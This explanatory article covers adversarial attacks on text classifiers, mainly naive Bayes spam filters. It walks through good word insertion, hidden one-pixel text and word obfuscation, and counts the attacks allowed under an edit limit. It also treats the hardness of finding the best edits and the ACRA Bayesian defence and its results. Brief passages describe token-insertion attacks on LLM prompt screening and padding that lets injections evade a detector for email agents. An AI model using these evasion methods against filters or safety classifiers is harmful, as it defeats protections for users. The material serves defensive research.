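# Limiting the number of edits an attacker can make to a classified text

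## The filter, the attacker and the limit on edits

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing. Mail providers use classifiers to separate spam from legitimate mail, and companies that offer large language models (the programs behind chatbots) use them to screen users' prompts. Some people want their text to be mislabeled. A spammer whose message lands in the junk folder can change a few words and send it again, and there are too many possible changes to test the classifier against each one. Designers therefore often assume that an attacker makes at most k edits, or that each edit makes the attack less worthwhile to him. An edit is one insertion, deletion or substitution, and k is the edit limit. The assumption makes the defender's problem feasible to compute, but a real attacker can still make more edits than she assumed.

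### Binary word features and naive Bayes

The spam filter is the simplest setting for this problem and will be the running example. *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) described a filter that learns from messages people have already sorted. The filter represents each message as a row of binary word features. Each feature is 1 if its word is present and 0 if it is not. The number of features varies widely between filters. Sahami and colleagues kept 500, while *Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) used 54 words and a public collection of 4,601 emails.

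This representation doesn't record word order or repetition. Using "meeting" twenty times in a message produces the same row as using it once. McCallum and Nigam's *A Comparison of Event Models for Naive Bayes Text Classification* distinguishes this version of naive Bayes from one that uses word counts, where repetition matters.

Naive Bayes is the rule that turns the row into a verdict. From the sorted messages one estimates how often each word occurs in spam and how often in legitimate mail. For a new message with features $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the odds that it is spam are then

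$$\frac{P(\text{spam} \mid x)}{P(\text{legit} \mid x)} = \frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(x_i \mid \text{legit})}$$

The method is called naive because it assumes that, within spam and within legitimate mail, each word occurs independently of the others. Words in real language are not independent, and Sahami and colleagues doubted that the resulting probabilities were very accurate. They still used them, but classified a message as junk only if its spam probability exceeded 99.9%, because losing a legitimate message is worse than reading an advertisement.

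The product in the formula runs over every word in the vocabulary, so a word's absence also counts as evidence. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum in which each word contributes a weight, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter compares the total with a threshold.

In a toy example, the filter uses four words, and spam and legitimate mail are equally common. It classifies a message as spam if the message's spam probability is above one half.

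| Word | Share of spam that contains it | Share of legitimate mail that contains it |
|---|---|---|
| "free" | 80% | 10% |
| "meeting" | 5% | 50% |
| "attached" | 5% | 50% |
| "thanks" | 5% | 50% |

The probability that a spam message contains "free" and none of the other three words is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.686. For a legitimate message it is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125. The spam probability of such a message is therefore 0.686 / (0.686 + 0.0125), or about 0.98, and the filter blocks it.

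### Attacks on the training data and attacks on the finished filter

A spammer can corrupt the messages a filter learns from, or write messages that the trained filter mislabels. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, call the first a causative attack and the second an exploratory attack.

The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes a causative attack on SpamBayes, a filter that scores email by its words. The attacker sends mail full of dictionary words. Once the filter has trained on this mail as spam, it gives every word in that dictionary a higher spam score and starts sending legitimate messages to the junk folder. Training attacks can also help spam get past a filter. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) sent a self-training filter spam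 messages whose only text was a random eight-letter word, which lowered the spam probability of every real spam word. The share of spam that the filter caught fell from 99.80% to under 97%, but he needed 341,700 extra messages to do this.

The attacker in such a campaign relies on sending messages, so a limit on the edits within each one would hardly hinder him. Edit limits apply to attacks on a finished filter, the only kind considered from here on. Naveiro and colleagues explicitly make the usual accompanying assumptions that the training data are clean and that the attacker edits only his own malicious messages.

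### The good word attack

*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) sets out the attack that most later work on edit limits in spam filtering uses as its example. The spammer adds "good words", which are common in legitimate mail and rare in spam, until their negative weights cancel the positive weights of the sales pitch. Because the score is a sum of word weights, the added words don't have to relate to the rest of the message.

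The attacker first has to find words that make a message look legitimate. If he has no access to the filter, he must guess, which Lowd and Meek call a passive attack. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers had already padded their mail with them. Words chosen only because they are frequent in English helped, but only in very large numbers. The best guesses came from ranking words by how much more often they occur in ordinary English, such as news articles, than in spam.

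In an active attack, the spammer can send test messages and see how the filter labels them. He takes a legitimate message and changes it into a spam message one word at a time until the label changes. To this message, which the filter only just labels as spam, he adds each word of a dictionary in turn. Any word that changes the label back to legitimate is a good word. Adding 150 words or fewer, by either method, got half of the previously blocked spam past the filters.

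Paul Graham, an early advocate of Bayesian filtering, argued in 2002 that adding innocent words to spam should not work. According to Graham-Cumming, his reason was that the most innocent words are the names of a recipient's friends and the vocabulary of their job, which differ from person to person and which no spammer can know. That is a reasonable defence of a personal filter, but Lowd and Meek trained one filter for everybody, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Against a shared filter, the spammer only needs words that are innocent on average.

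Chosen words still work better than random ones against newer systems. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) reports that a linear detector for AI email assistants missed more attacks when well-chosen words such as "please" and "minutes" were repeated, but not when random harmless padding was added.

### Why spammers add words

Here is what happens in the toy filter when the spammer starts from the blocked message and adds good words.

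| Message | Spam probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "free" | 0.98 | blocked |
| "free" and one good word | 0.74 | blocked |
| "free" and two good words | 0.13 | delivered |
| "free" and three good words | 0.01 | delivered |

For the message with two good words, the spam side of the calculation is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0019. The legitimate side is still 0.0125, because each good word is as likely to be present as absent in legitimate mail. The probability of spam is 0.0019 / 0.0144, or about 0.13. Each added good word divides the odds of spam by 19.

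Deleting "free" would divide the odds of spam by 36, so it lowers them more than adding one good word does. The deletion is not quite enough on its own, because a message without any good words is still suspicious, and the spam probability drops only to 0.60. It also removes the spammer's offer, and a message without the offer may reach the inbox but earn nothing. Adding "meeting" and "attached" at the bottom of the page leaves the offer intact.

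An attacker's additions can be invisible to the reader. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*, which draws on monitoring of malicious email from March 2024 to July 2025, shows a fake PayPal message with the sentence "Great news, we've got your order" in type one pixel high. The recipient sees only the scam, but a filter that works from the email's raw source also processes the cheerful sentence.

An attacker can remove a word from the filter's features without removing it from the message by disguising it. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) lists "free" among the words with large spam weights and describes how spammers broke such words into pieces, as in "V-I-A-G-R-A". Removing words is therefore generally harder for the spammer than adding them, but misspelling the pitch is fairly easy and does much less harm to the message than dropping it. Additions are still, in theory,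 the easiest edits to deny the attacker, and *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) argues that a spammer who gains nothing from good words has to put more work into writing substantially new spam.

### What the defender has to work with

Frequent retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found to work. Under their strongest attack, naive Bayes blocked 87% less spam. After they retrained the filter on attacked messages, it blocked slightly more than it had before any attack. But retraining repairs the filter only after the damage is done, and it depends on the filter's owner moving faster than the spammers, which Lowd and Meek said they assumed and hoped would happen. Biggio and colleagues argue that a designer should instead simulate the likely attacks before she deploys the filter. To do that, she needs to specify what the attacker can do.

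She also sees only the message as the attacker changed it, not the original. Plain naive Bayes treats the changed text as if it were the original. Gallego Alcalá (2021), in *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured the effect on accuracy with the same collection of 4,601 emails. The accuracy of naive Bayes fell from 0.891 on clean data to 0.774 on attacked data. Accuracy on clean data was a poor guide to accuracy under attack. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, was the most accurate of his four classifiers on clean data, at 0.946, and the least accurate under attack, at 0.663.

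The toy filter shows where the error comes from. Its figure of 0.0019 is the probability that spam contains "free" and exactly those two good words by chance. Spam that contains "free" alone is 361 times as common. If an attacker adds the two good words to even a modest share of those messages, most spam with this combination of words is edited spam, and 0.0019 is a large underestimate.

To correct it, the defender has to consider every original message that the attacker could have turned into the one she received. These originals make up the origin set. If the attacker adds at most two good words, then "free, meeting, attached" has four possible originals: the message itself, the message without "meeting", the message without "attached", and "free" alone. The attack set contains every message that the attacker could make from a given original. Limiting the number of edits shrinks both sets.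 Without a limit, an attacker who can switch all n features on and off can turn any message into any of the 2ⁿ possible messages, so the defender can infer almost nothing about the original from the message she receives.

### Three choices inside a limit

The limit "at most k edits" is incomplete until the defender specifies which operations the attacker may use, what unit to count them in, and how many to allow.

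Biggio and colleagues let the attacker insert good words and obfuscate bad ones, which switches binary features from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. They limit the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which the original and altered rows differ. The attacker can then find the best attack on a linear filter by going through the words from the largest weight to the smallest, ignoring sign, and switching each one that helps until the limit is reached. Naveiro and colleagues allow insertions only. With a limit of two edits, an attacker who can only insert words can lower the toy filter's spam probability to 0.13, as above. An attacker who can also delete words can lower it to 0.07 by removing "free" and adding one good word. For running text, the corresponding count is the edit distance, the smallest number of permitted edits that turns one text into the other. If insertions, deletions and substitutions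 are all permitted, this is the Levenshtein distance.

The choice of unit can change the count far more than that. Suppose a filter splits text at spaces and "f-r-e-e" is not in its vocabulary.

| Change to a message that contains "free" but not "meeting" | Edits in characters | Edits in words | Edits in binary features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write "f-r-e-e" for "free" | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Append "meeting" | 8, with the space | 1 | 1 |
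| Append "meeting" twenty times | 160 | 20 | 1 |

A limit of five characters would allow the disguise but not the good word, although each is a single edit to the features. Attackers work in several of these units. *Exploring Content Concealment in Email* (2024) counted 186 emails in which the sender broke up suspicious words with hidden characters, and 23 in which the sender inserted whole hidden words into sentences. Cisco Talos also found hidden paragraphs, which an attacker can add in one step but which a defender who counts words would record as dozens of edits. For language models, edits can also be counted in tokens, the words or parts of words into which the model splits its text.

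Biggio and colleagues repeated their evaluation at higher and higher limits on the number of edits to see how gradually performance declined. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, two standard ways of fitting the word weights, performed almost identically with no edits, but logistic regression held up better under attack, according to the summary in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*.

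Naveiro and colleagues call the simplest complete specification k-GWI, a good word insertion attack that adds at most k words, each switching one binary feature from 0 to 1. The defender chooses k, but the attacker chooses m, the number of words he actually adds, and has no reason to keep it below k.

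## How many attacks remain under a limit

A defender can use an edit limit to test her filter by searching the attack set of a known spam message for a version that gets through. When a new message arrives, she can also search its origin set for texts the sender may have started from. Each search is feasible only if the set is small, and the attack set can be billions of times larger than the origin set.

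### Counting good word attacks

Take a filter with n binary word features, a spam message that contains none of the n words, and an attacker who only inserts words. Without a limit he can add any subset of the words, so he has 2ⁿ possible messages, including the one he leaves alone. If he adds at most k words, he has one way to add nothing, n ways to add one word, n(n−1)/2 ways to add two, and so on. The total is

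$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} = 1 + n + \frac{n(n-1)}{2} + \dots + \binom{n}{k}$$

where $\binom{n}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose i words out of n. When n is much larger than k, the last term dominates the sum and is close to nᵏ/k!. This is why Naveiro and colleagues describe the move to k-GWI as a reduction from 2ⁿ manipulations to the order of nᵏ.

Here are the counts for the 54 words in their email collection and for a filter with 500 words, the number Sahami and colleagues kept.

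| Edit limit k | Possible messages, 54 words | Possible messages, 500 words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 501 |
| 2 | 1,486 | 125,251 |
| 3 | 26,290 | 20,833,751 |
| no limit | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 3.3 × 10¹⁵⁰ |

A computer that tests a million messages per second would get through the 26,290 possible under a limit of three in a fraction of a second, but it would need about 570 years for the 1.8 × 10¹⁶ possible without a limit. Both counts are maximums, because a spammer can't add a word that his message already contains. If it contains 10 of the 54 words, he has 44 left to add, and a limit of three gives him 14,235 possible messages.

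### Working back from the message that arrives

The defender undoes an insertion by removing a word, and she can only remove words that are in the message. The size of the origin set therefore depends on how many of the filter's words the message contains, not on the size of the filter's vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 50,000 words and a message contains 10 of them, the message has 11 possible originals when the attacker adds at most one word, 56 when he adds at most two and 176 when he adds at most three.

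Without a limit, the message still has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible originals. For a short message, then, most of the reduction in possible originals comes from assuming that the attacker only inserts words, and limiting the number of insertions adds little. The limit matters more in longer messages. If 40 of the 54 words are present, the origin set has about 1.1 × 10¹² members without a limit and 10,701 with a limit of three.

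This advantage depends on the attacker never deleting anything. If he can remove features as well as add them, any of the 54 features may differ from the original, including the 44 words that the defender doesn't see in the text. Under a limit of two edits, the number of possible originals then rises from 56 to 1,486, which is also the number of possible attacks.

### Texts made of tokens

The gap between the two sets is much wider in running text, where the attacker chooses which tokens to insert and where. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) counts the attacks on a prompt for an attacker who adds tokens only at the end (a suffix), one who inserts a single block anywhere, and one who scatters tokens through the text. Let L be the length of the original prompt and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The table applies the paper's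 formulas to a prompt of 20 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and exactly two insertions.

| Where the attacker inserts | Growth of the attack set | Attacked texts | Candidate originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | Vᵏ | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1 |
| In one block, anywhere | L × Vᵏ | 5.25 × 10¹⁰ | 21 |
| Scattered | $\binom{L+k}{k}$ × Vᵏ | 5.8 × 10¹¹ | 231 |

In every row, there are 2.5 billion times as many attacked texts as candidate originals, because there are 50,000² ways to choose the two added tokens. The attacker chooses both the tokens and their positions, but the defender can read the tokens in the message and only has to guess which two of the 22 he added. There are 22 × 21 / 2 = 231 pairs to try, and sometimes fewer distinct originals, because removing either of two identical neighbours leaves the same text. If she also allows for one added token or none, she has at most 254 candidates.

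Kumar and colleagues conclude that listing the attacked prompts is infeasible. Their defence instead works from the candidate originals, which it produces by erasing tokens from the received text. If that text has n tokens and the attacker can add at most k, the number of candidates grows in proportion to k when the added tokens form a suffix, to n × k when they form one block, and to nᵏ when they are scattered.

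The number of candidate originals therefore depends heavily on whether a long insertion is in one piece. Suppose a message of 150 tokens may contain one hidden paragraph of up to 50 tokens, like the ones Cisco Talos found in email. The defender has 6,276 candidate originals if she assumes a single block, and more than 10⁴⁰ if the 50 tokens could be anywhere. At the time of writing, Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack on language models that scattered its tokens. The automated attacks they discuss used suffixes or blocks.

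Deletions reverse the advantage. An attacker who deletes two tokens from a text of 22 has at most 231 options. The defender receives the remaining 20 tokens and has to guess where the missing tokens were and what they were, which leaves up to 5.8 × 10¹¹ possible originals.

An attacker who replaces two tokens in a 20-token text can choose among 190 pairs of positions and about 2.5 billion pairs of new tokens, which gives about 4.75 × 10¹¹ possible texts. Undoing the attack means guessing which tokens were replaced and what the original tokens were, which gives the same number of possibilities.

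The count is smaller if the attacker only swaps words for near-synonyms. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives its simulated attacker up to 15 alternatives for each word. A text of 20 words has 190 pairs of words, so two substitutions can produce at most 190 × 15² = 42,750 texts. The defender gets an equally short list of possible originals only if she knows the attacker's synonym lists and each original word is listed as a synonym of the word that replaced it.

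### Polynomial only while k stays fixed

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the time to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Checking every attack of at most k edits is tractable in this sense for any fixed k. With k = 3, the number of attacks grows as the cube of n, the number of words in the filter, so a filter with twice as many words has about eight times as many attacks to check. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem is tractable for any model that computes its answer in polynomial time, because one can try every set of at most k features in about nᵏ steps.

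The limit k is in the exponent, so raising it increases the number of possible messages far more than enlarging the vocabulary does, and the problem is tractable only for small k. With 54 words, a limit of five allows about 3.5 million messages and a limit of ten allows about 30 billion.

The limit also has to be a fixed number of edits, not a share of the text, because under a percentage limit the number of possible texts grows exponentially with the length of the text. Lei and colleagues, for example, let their attacker replace up to 20% of the words. In a text of 100 words with 15 alternatives for each, that allows about 1.8 × 10⁴⁴ possible texts.

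Apart from lowering k, the defender can reduce n. Naveiro and colleagues suggest assuming that the attacker can't touch certain words. If he can insert only 27 of the 54 words, a limit of three leaves 3,304 possible messages instead of 26,290, or about one eighth. It is sensible to rule out words that count towards spam, such as "free", since adding them only raises the spam probability that a naive Bayes filter assigns. This also shrinks the origin set. If 4 of the 10 words in a received message are ruled out, the attacker can have inserted only the other 6, and the number of originals for k = 3 falls from 176 to 42.

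Ruling out positions works the same way for tokens. The suffix attack is the extreme case, where the attacker can edit only at the end of the text. But each restriction adds an assumption about the attacker, who can violate it without making more than k edits.

### Finding the best k edits

Nobody would need to list the attacks if there were a quick way to find the best one. Biggio and colleagues' method of going through the words by weight does this for a linear filter. Researchers have studied whether a similar shortcut exists for other models, mainly because they wanted to explain decisions. Someone whose paper a program has rejected may ask for the smallest change that would have got it accepted, and a spammer wants to know the same about his email.

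*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) examines this question for binary features that can change in either direction. For a single decision tree, an algorithm can work up from the leaves, calculating at each branching point the fewest features that must change to reach a leaf with the other label. The number at the root is the answer for the whole tree. This takes time proportional to the size of the tree, whatever k is.

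For neural networks the problem is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for all cases could be used to solve thousands of other problems quickly, and nobody has found a fast method for any of them. The proof works for a spam filter that delivers a message only if it contains at least one word from every pair on some list. If a spammer's message starts with none of these words, finding the fewest words to add is the vertex cover problem, a standard NP-complete problem about networks of points and lines. A neural network with only a few layers can represent any such filter, so a general method for finding the best k edits would also have to solve vertex cover. The spammer only adds words, so restricting attackers to insertions doesn't make the problem easy.

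A faster method may still exist when k is small. Vertex cover can be solved in about 2ᵏ × n steps, where n is the size of the network. With n = 500 and k = 10, that is 512,000 steps, compared with about 10²⁷ for nᵏ. If every model allowed a method like this, a defender could allow much higher limits.

Ordyniak and colleagues give strong evidence that no such method exists for random forests and other majority votes among decision trees. They show that the problem is "W[1]-hard" in k, which means that a method that kept k out of the exponent of n would also give such a method for finding k points in a network that are all connected to each other. Specialists widely believe that no such method exists for the network problem. An earlier version of the paper, *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2024), proves this hardness for insertions alone, and for votes in which every member is small.

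Some models with a simple structure allow a faster search for the best attack. A decision list is a series of if-then rules that the program tries in order. Finding the best *k* edits is hard for decision lists in general, but if no rule has more than *a* conditions, an algorithm by Ordyniak and colleagues needs only about *aᵏ* steps times the square of the list's size. For rules with three conditions and a limit of five edits, *aᵏ* is 243.

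These hardness results all describe the worst case, and a particular spam filter may be much easier to search. They also hinder the defender more than the attacker. A spammer can use any set of k edits that works, even if it isn't the best, and can check a candidate by running the filter once. A defender who wants to prove that no k edits work has to rule out every possible set.

### When greedy search is good enough

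Attackers and testers often use greedy search. They try each possible edit on its own, keep the one that helps most, and repeat until they have made k edits. With 100 words, 15 alternatives for each and a limit of 20 edits, this takes at most 30,000 tests instead of 10⁴⁴.

Greedy search finds the best attack on a linear filter, because each word's effect on the score doesn't depend on the other words. Greedy search can fail badly when words work in combination. Suppose a filter treats "meeting" and "attached" as signs of legitimate mail only when both are present. Neither word helps on its own, so a spammer using greedy search with two edits may add two mildly useful words and never try the pair that would have worked.

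Lei and colleagues proved that choosing the best k replacements is NP-hard even for some convex classifiers. They then asked when greedy search comes with a guarantee. By a classical theorem, greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score if the attack is submodular, meaning that an edit never helps more after other edits than it would have helped before them.

The condition holds for two kinds of neural network, but only in simplified form. One is a convolutional network, which scores short windows of neighbouring words. The windows must not overlap, the final weights must not be negative, and the attacker may consider only replacements that raise the response of every word-pattern detector. The other is a recurrent network, which reads the text word by word. It must carry only one number from each word to the next and have positive weights and a suitably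 curved response. The recurrent classifier that Lei and colleagues attacked had 512 hidden units instead of one, so their theorem doesn't apply to it.

Even where the guarantee applies, 63% of the best score may not be enough to change the label. Suppose a filter delivers any message with a "legitimate" score above 80, and the best k edits would raise a message's score from 0 to 100. Greedy search is guaranteed to reach only 63, so a defender who uses it to test her filter and finds no successful attack can't conclude that none exists.

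Greedy search missed attacks in Lei and colleagues' own experiments. They compared search methods on a convolutional classifier trained on a public collection of spam and legitimate email, allowing up to 20% of the words to be replaced. Ordinary greedy search changed the label in 24.9% of cases. Their own method, which picks five words to which the classifier's output is especially sensitive and tries combinations of replacements for them, changed it in 45.3% of cases and took less than a third of the time. Part of the difference may be an artifact of random noise in the classifier's output, which they suggest often hid the small effect of a single replacement.

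## A Bayesian classifier that sums over possible original messages

After searching for attacks on her filter, a defender still has to label each new message. Naveiro and colleagues introduced the term k-GWI while working on this problem. Their method, ACRA (adversarial classification based on adversarial risk analysis), keeps the naive Bayes filter but replaces one number in it, the probability that a piece of spam would look like the message she received. The replacement is a sum over all the messages the spammer could have started from.

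### The decision rule

The classifier receives a message x′, which may be an edited version of an original message x. It uses Bayes' rule to compare how often spam produces x′ with how often legitimate mail does. It can estimate the frequency for legitimate mail directly from the labeled training mail, because people who write legitimate mail don't edit it to fool the filter. This doesn't work for spam, because the training mail contains only unedited spam.

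Edited spam comes about in two steps. A spammer writes an original x, with probability P(x | spam), and then turns it into x′, with probability P(x → x′). The product of the two is the probability of one route to x′. Adding up the routes from every member of the origin set, written O(x′), gives

$$P(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x \in O(x')} P(x \to x') \, P(x \mid \text{spam})$$

The received message is itself a member of the origin set, since the spammer may have changed nothing. The defender blocks x′ if

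$$P(\text{spam}) \sum_{x \in O(x')} P(x \to x') \, P(x \mid \text{spam}) \; > \; c \; P(\text{legit}) \, P(x' \mid \text{legit})$$

where c is how much worse it is to block a legitimate message than to deliver spam. With c = 1, she blocks any message that is more likely than not to be spam. Naveiro and colleagues also tried three stricter settings, in which a correct label earned one point, a delivered spam message lost one, and a blocked legitimate message lost 2, 5 or 10. Those scores make c equal to 1.5, 3 and 5.5, so the defender blocks a message only if its spam probability exceeds 0.60, 0.75 or 0.85.

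The limit k determines which originals are in the sum and which edits the spammer can choose from. Everything else the defender believes about the spammer goes into the weights P(x → x′). If she believes that spammers never edit, x′ gets weight 1, every other original gets 0, and the rule is ordinary naive Bayes. If some legitimate senders also reworded their mail to get past the filter, she would need a second sum of the same kind on the right-hand side.

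### One or two added words in the toy filter

The toy filter gave the message that contains "free", "meeting" and "attached" but not "thanks" a spam probability of 0.13 and delivered it. Suppose the defender believes that every spammer adds as many good words as the limit permits and picks them at random.

| Possible original | Share of spam | Weight if k = 1 | Weight if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
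| "free" | 0.6859 | 0 | 1/3 |
| "free", "meeting" | 0.0361 | 1/2 | 0 |
| "free", "attached" | 0.0361 | 1/2 | 0 |
| "free", "meeting", "attached" | 0.0019 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.0361 | 0.2286 |
| Spam probability of the received message | | 0.74 | 0.95 |

When k = 1, a spammer who starts from "free" and "meeting" has two good words left to choose from, and he picks "attached" half the time. A spammer who starts from "free" alone can't reach the received message with a single addition. When k = 2, he can, and he picks the right pair of words one time in three. The weights on the two middle rows drop to zero, because a spammer who started there would have added both remaining words and sent a message with all four words.

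The legitimate side is still 0.0125. The spam probability is therefore 0.0361 / 0.0486, or 0.74, for k = 1 and 0.2286 / 0.2411, or 0.95, for k = 2. With c = 1, the defender now blocks the message under either limit. With c = 3, she still delivers it when k = 1, since 0.74 is just under 0.75.

The correction also makes the filter block legitimate messages that contain exactly these three words, which make up 1.25% of all legitimate mail. These messages have the same values for all four features as the edited spam, so no rule that uses only those features can separate them.

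Across all messages, though, the corrected filter with k = 2 blocks 5% of legitimate mail, while the plain filter blocks 16.25%, mostly messages that contain none of the four words. The defender assumes that every spammer adds two good words, so she concludes that a message with fewer than two can't be spam and delivers it.

Assuming that every spammer adds two words is dangerous, because a spam message that says only "free" then gets a spam probability of zero. The corrected filter would catch under 1% of unedited spam, compared with 97% for plain naive Bayes. If the defender keeps the two-word limit but changes the weights, assuming that half of all spammers leave their messages alone and the other half add two words, the filter blocks every message that contains only "free". It then catches 80% of spam, whether edited or not, and blocks 10% of legitimate mail.

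### Where the weights come from

Earlier researchers mostly treated spam filtering as a game in which each side knows the other's gains, costs and beliefs. A defender with that knowledge could work out how the spammer would change any original message, and Gallego Alcalá points out that every weight would then be 0 or 1. For example, if the defender is sure that the spammer always adds "meeting" and "attached", the message above gets a spam probability of 0.98. But a message with "free", "meeting" and "thanks" gets a spam probability of 0, so a spammer who adds "thanks" instead of "attached" gets past the filter.

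Naveiro and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect spammers and filter designers to know this much about each other. They use adversarial risk analysis, a branch of decision theory used to advise one side in a conflict while treating the other side's choices as uncertain. The defender writes down what she thinks the spammer wants and believes, with a range around each guess, and simulates his choices many times.

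For a given original, one simulation goes as follows. The computer draws values for the spammer's gain if the message is delivered, his loss if it is blocked, his cost for each added word and his appetite for risk. For every permitted edit, including no edit, it also draws p, the spammer's own estimate of the chance that the filter will block the result. The simulated spammer then chooses the edit with the highest value of

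$$p \times u(\text{blocked}) + (1 - p) \times u(\text{delivered})$$

where u is what each outcome is worth to him after he has paid for the edit. The computer repeats this with fresh draws, 1,000 times in the paper's main experiments. If 300 of the 1,000 simulated spammers turn x into x′, the weight P(x → x′) is 0.3.

The experiments centred both the gain and the loss on 5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, which assumes the defender knows them to within a few percent. The spammer's estimate p is much harder to model, because it depends on how he thinks the filter works, which depends on what he thinks the defender expects him to do, and so on without end. Naveiro and colleagues stop this regress at the first step. They centre p on a rough spam probability that counts every possible original in full, as if the spammer were certain to turn each of them into this message. In the toy filter with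 k = 1, that rough probability is 0.86, compared with 0.74 after weighting.

They then give p a distribution around this centre. A spread factor between 0.01 and 0.9 sets the variance as a fraction of the largest variance the distribution can have while keeping a single peak. The defender sets a higher factor when she is less sure of her assumptions about the spammer.

### What one verdict costs

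The computation needed to label one message is the number of simulations per original message, times the size of the origin set, times the computation per simulation. The computation per simulation also grows with k, because each simulated spammer has to compare every edit he could make. The table gives the totals for a message that contains 10 of the filter's 54 words, with 1,000 simulations per original.

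| Edit limit k | Possible originals | Simulated spammers | Edits they compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11,000 | 505,000 |
| 2 | 56 | 56,000 | 60 million |
| 3 | 176 | 176,000 | 3.0 billion |

The origin set is small, but to find out how likely each original is, the defender also has to search that original's attack set. This takes three billion comparisons for a single email, which is far too many for a mail provider.

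Naveiro and colleagues offer several ways to reduce the computation. The defender can draw a random sample from the origin set, picking common originals more often than rare ones, and estimate the sum from that sample. The amount of computation then depends on the size of the sample rather than the size of the origin set. The defender can also stop sampling early. After each draw, the computer updates the estimate and its margin of error, and it blocks the message as soon as the estimate is two standard deviations above the threshold.

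The defender can also reduce computation by running fewer simulations for each original. With few simulations, many possible edits never come up, so the defender adds one to every count to keep their weights from being zero by accident. This is harmless when k = 1 and a spammer has about 45 options. When k = 2, the spammer has about 1,000 options, so even with 1,000 simulations the added counts would make up half of the total and make the weights much closer to uniform. Naveiro and colleagues also suggest calculating the weights carefully for some pairs of messages and fitting a regression to predict the rest. Each original's contribution is independent of the others, so several processors can share the work.

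### Results on spam

The main experiment used Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam. In each of 100 repetitions, Naveiro and colleagues split the collection at random, trained on 75% of it and tested on the rest. A simulated spammer attacked the test mail by adding at most one word to each spam message (1-GWI). He knew the probability that the filter would block each version, which is the worst case for the filter in that respect.

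The table shows the results with c = 1 and a spread factor of 0.1. The speed-ups are relative to running ACRA on the whole origin set.

| Method | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate | Median speed-up | Mean speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRA, all originals | 0.919 | 0.019 | 0.177 | 1 | 1 |
| ACRA, 75% of originals | 0.912 | 0.032 | 0.174 | 1.31 | 4.86 |
| ACRA, 50% | 0.905 | 0.027 | 0.199 | 2.00 | 5.30 |
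| ACRA, 25% | 0.885 | 0.021 | 0.260 | 3.69 | 6.20 |
| ACRA, 10% | 0.841 | 0.016 | 0.370 | not reported | not reported |
| Naive Bayes | 0.761 | about 0.068 | 0.500 | | |

The paper lists the false positive rate of naive Bayes as 0.680, which is probably a misprint. Spam makes up 39% of the collection, so a filter that missed half the spam and blocked 68% of the legitimate mail would have an accuracy of 0.39, but the accuracy in the same row is 0.761. A rate of 0.068 fits that accuracy and is close to the 0.066 that the paper reports for naive Bayes in a later experiment.

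ACRA cut the share of spam that got through from 50% to 18%, and it also blocked less legitimate mail. Its score of 0.919 on attacked mail is higher than the 0.891 that Gallego Alcalá measured for naive Bayes on clean mail. Naveiro and colleagues found the same thing in their own comparison and offer two explanations. The first is that allowing for an attacker may act like a penalty that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. The second, which also applies to the toy filter, is that the simulated spammer rarely leaves his message unedited, so when a legitimate message looks like unedited spam, ACRA gives very little weight to the possibility that it is.

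That second explanation is a reason for caution about the low false positive rate. Naveiro and colleagues report ACRA's results only on attacked mail. Real mail contains a good deal of unedited spam, and a filter that has learned to pass messages that look unedited may deliver some of it.

Sampling half of the originals lowered accuracy by little more than one point. With a 10% sample, ACRA still beat naive Bayes but missed 37% of the spam. Most of the errors are missed spam because the stopping rule lets doubtful messages through. ACRA blocks a message only when its estimate exceeds the threshold by twice the margin of error, and a small sample makes that margin wide. For a mail provider, missing some spam is better than blocking legitimate mail.

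The mean speed-ups are much larger than the medians because a few messages were so obviously spam that sampling stopped after very few draws. In a separate test without early stopping, sharing the work among a processor's 16 cores made ACRA 4.5 times faster in the median case.

For two added words (2-GWI), Naveiro and colleagues sampled half of the possible original messages and tested on two more collections: Enron-Spam, built around the mail of Enron employees, and Ling-Spam, built around a mailing list for linguists.

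| Collection | Method | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | ACRA | 0.904 | 0.037 | 0.187 |
| Spambase | Naive Bayes | 0.724 | 0.066 | 0.601 |
| Enron-Spam | ACRA | 0.824 | 0.132 | 0.305 |
| Enron-Spam | Naive Bayes | 0.534 | 0.283 | 1.000 |
| Ling-Spam | ACRA | 0.958 | 0.039 | 0.057 |
| Ling-Spam | Naive Bayes | 0.800 | 0.040 | 1.000 |

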